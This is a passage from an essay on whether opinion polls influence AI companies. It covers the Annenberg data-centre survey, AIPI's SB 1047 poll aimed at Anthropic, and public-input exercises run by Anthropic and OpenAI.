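The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area (31% strongly), while 21% were in favour and 30% were neutral. Only 14% expected AI to have a positive effect on household utility costs. Annenberg began interviewing in mid-February, after Microsoft's announcement, so this survey can't have prompted the announcement. The companies hardly needed a survey to notice local opposition, since residents who attend planning meetings are more visible than poll results and can block construction.

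Companies respond more readily to opposition to data centres than to fears of catastrophe, probably because delays to a data centre cost them money straight away. The number of people who hold a view seems to matter less than what they can do about it. Far more people tell pollsters they want AI safety rules than say they oppose a data centre nearby. But OpenAI loses nothing when someone tells Quinnipiac they are worried about human survival, unless that person also cancels a subscription or votes on the issue.

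The data-centre pledges also change what future polls will measure. Annenberg asked about construction in general and didn't mention any benefits. If a pollster describes a data centre that pays for a new school, opposition will probably be lower, and the company could report the difference as a change in public opinion even though respondents were judging a different offer. None of these pledges addresses loss of control, since a data centre that lowers everyone's electricity bill can still train a model that nobody can stop.

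### A poll aimed at Anthropic

The clearest attempt to use a poll against a company's position on safety came in August 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm. AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* reports a survey of 1,000 voters on parts of the bill that Anthropic and others wanted to change.

| Disputed point | Keep the stricter version | Change it |
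|---|---|---|
| Enforce safety standards before any harm occurs | 69% | 17% |
| Broad protection for whistleblowers, including contractors | 69% | 17% |
| Keep the Frontier Model Division, a new state office | 56% | 16% |
| Leave the bill's overall strictness alone | 55% | 23% |
| Stop companies redacting their public safety plans | 51% | 25% |

Voters preferred the stricter version each time, but the wording of the questions favored it. In the question on overall strictness, the case for the stricter version was that AI was increasingly powerful and needed a "safety first approach", and the case against it was a possible chilling effect on innovation. Few people with no stake in an AI company will choose innovation over safety. On the Frontier Model Division, 28% took neither side, which is not surprising, since the office didn't exist and most voters had presumably just heard of it.

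Anthropic had written to legislators in July offering to support the bill if they made certain changes, but AIPI said the company was lobbying against its passage. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, concluded that policymakers "must take note" of the public's mandate. He did not address this conclusion to Anthropic, so the poll put pressure on the company mainly through California lawmakers.

It failed there too, since lawmakers soon dropped the Division and limited enforcement before harm occurs. On 21 August, Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company said it viewed the bill more favorably because the bill had improved. If the poll influenced Anthropic at all, it didn't persuade the company to withdraw its main requests.

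In the poll, 82% of respondents supported requiring models to have an emergency shutdown, which had more to do with loss of control than any of the disputed points. AIPI didn't list this requirement among the provisions under attack, so the result put no pressure on anyone.

### When companies ask the public themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have also run their own exercises, which have led to documented changes. In 2023, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI chatbot should follow. A survey company recruited them to resemble the population in age, sex, income and region. Participants voted on short statements written by others and could add their own. They contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

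Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and found that roughly half of it overlapped with the one its own staff had written. It trained a small research model on the public's version for comparison. Most of the public's principles didn't go into the product, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one from the public exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

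Participants could raise loss of control because they could write any rule they liked, for example that an AI must always let humans switch it off. But they were proposing rules for how a chatbot should behave, on the assumption that Anthropic would build one. A participant who thought nobody should build more powerful systems had no obvious place to say so, and that view couldn't have become a principle for training a chatbot even if people had voted for it.

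OpenAI's 2025 exercise had a similar limit. It asked more than 1,000 people in various countries to rank possible replies to a set of prompts, then compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI reported broad agreement and revised the document in some places where people disagreed with it. A company can use such rankings to learn whether people want a blunter answer to a question about politics, but rankings are a poor way to find out what risk of catastrophe people would accept in exchange for better medicine, or whether they want the next model at all.

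Both companies asked about matters on which they could easily accept the public's view. A company can add a principle on disability with little difficulty, but a public vote for a pause would put it in a very awkward position if it had promised to listen. The choice of topics needn't have been cynical, since ordinary users know much more about how they want a chatbot to talk to them than about how to contain a dangerous model. But the companies have consulted the public least on the decisions that matter most for catastrophic risk.

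### What would show that a poll mattered

For its disability principle, Anthropic reported whom it had asked, what they wanted and which line of which document changed. This is a good model of the evidence one would want for a safety commitment. A safety framework could provide similar evidence by citing a survey on acceptable risk next to a threshold and giving the earlier threshold for comparison.

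Companies may not want to admit to following polls, so internal records would be stronger evidence than public statements. Board papers showing that directors saw a poll result before a decision would help, particularly if an earlier draft lacked the commitment. Lawsuits sometimes make such papers public. Prospectuses for share offerings may also help a little. Anthropic warned investors in its leaked prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and it could also list public hostility as a business risk. That would show that Anthropic takes public opinion seriously, but not that it had changed a safeguard because of it.

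Without documents, researchers would have to infer the polls' influence from timing, which is especially difficult for September 2026. The incidents, the resignation, Amodei's essay and the polls came close together, and Quinnipiac University Poll introduced its results by referring to recent warnings about rogue agents. It is at least as plausible that the companies' conduct influenced the polls as the reverse. A better test would be a surprising poll result in a month with little AI news, followed by a commitment on the same subject from a company that had previously refused to make it.
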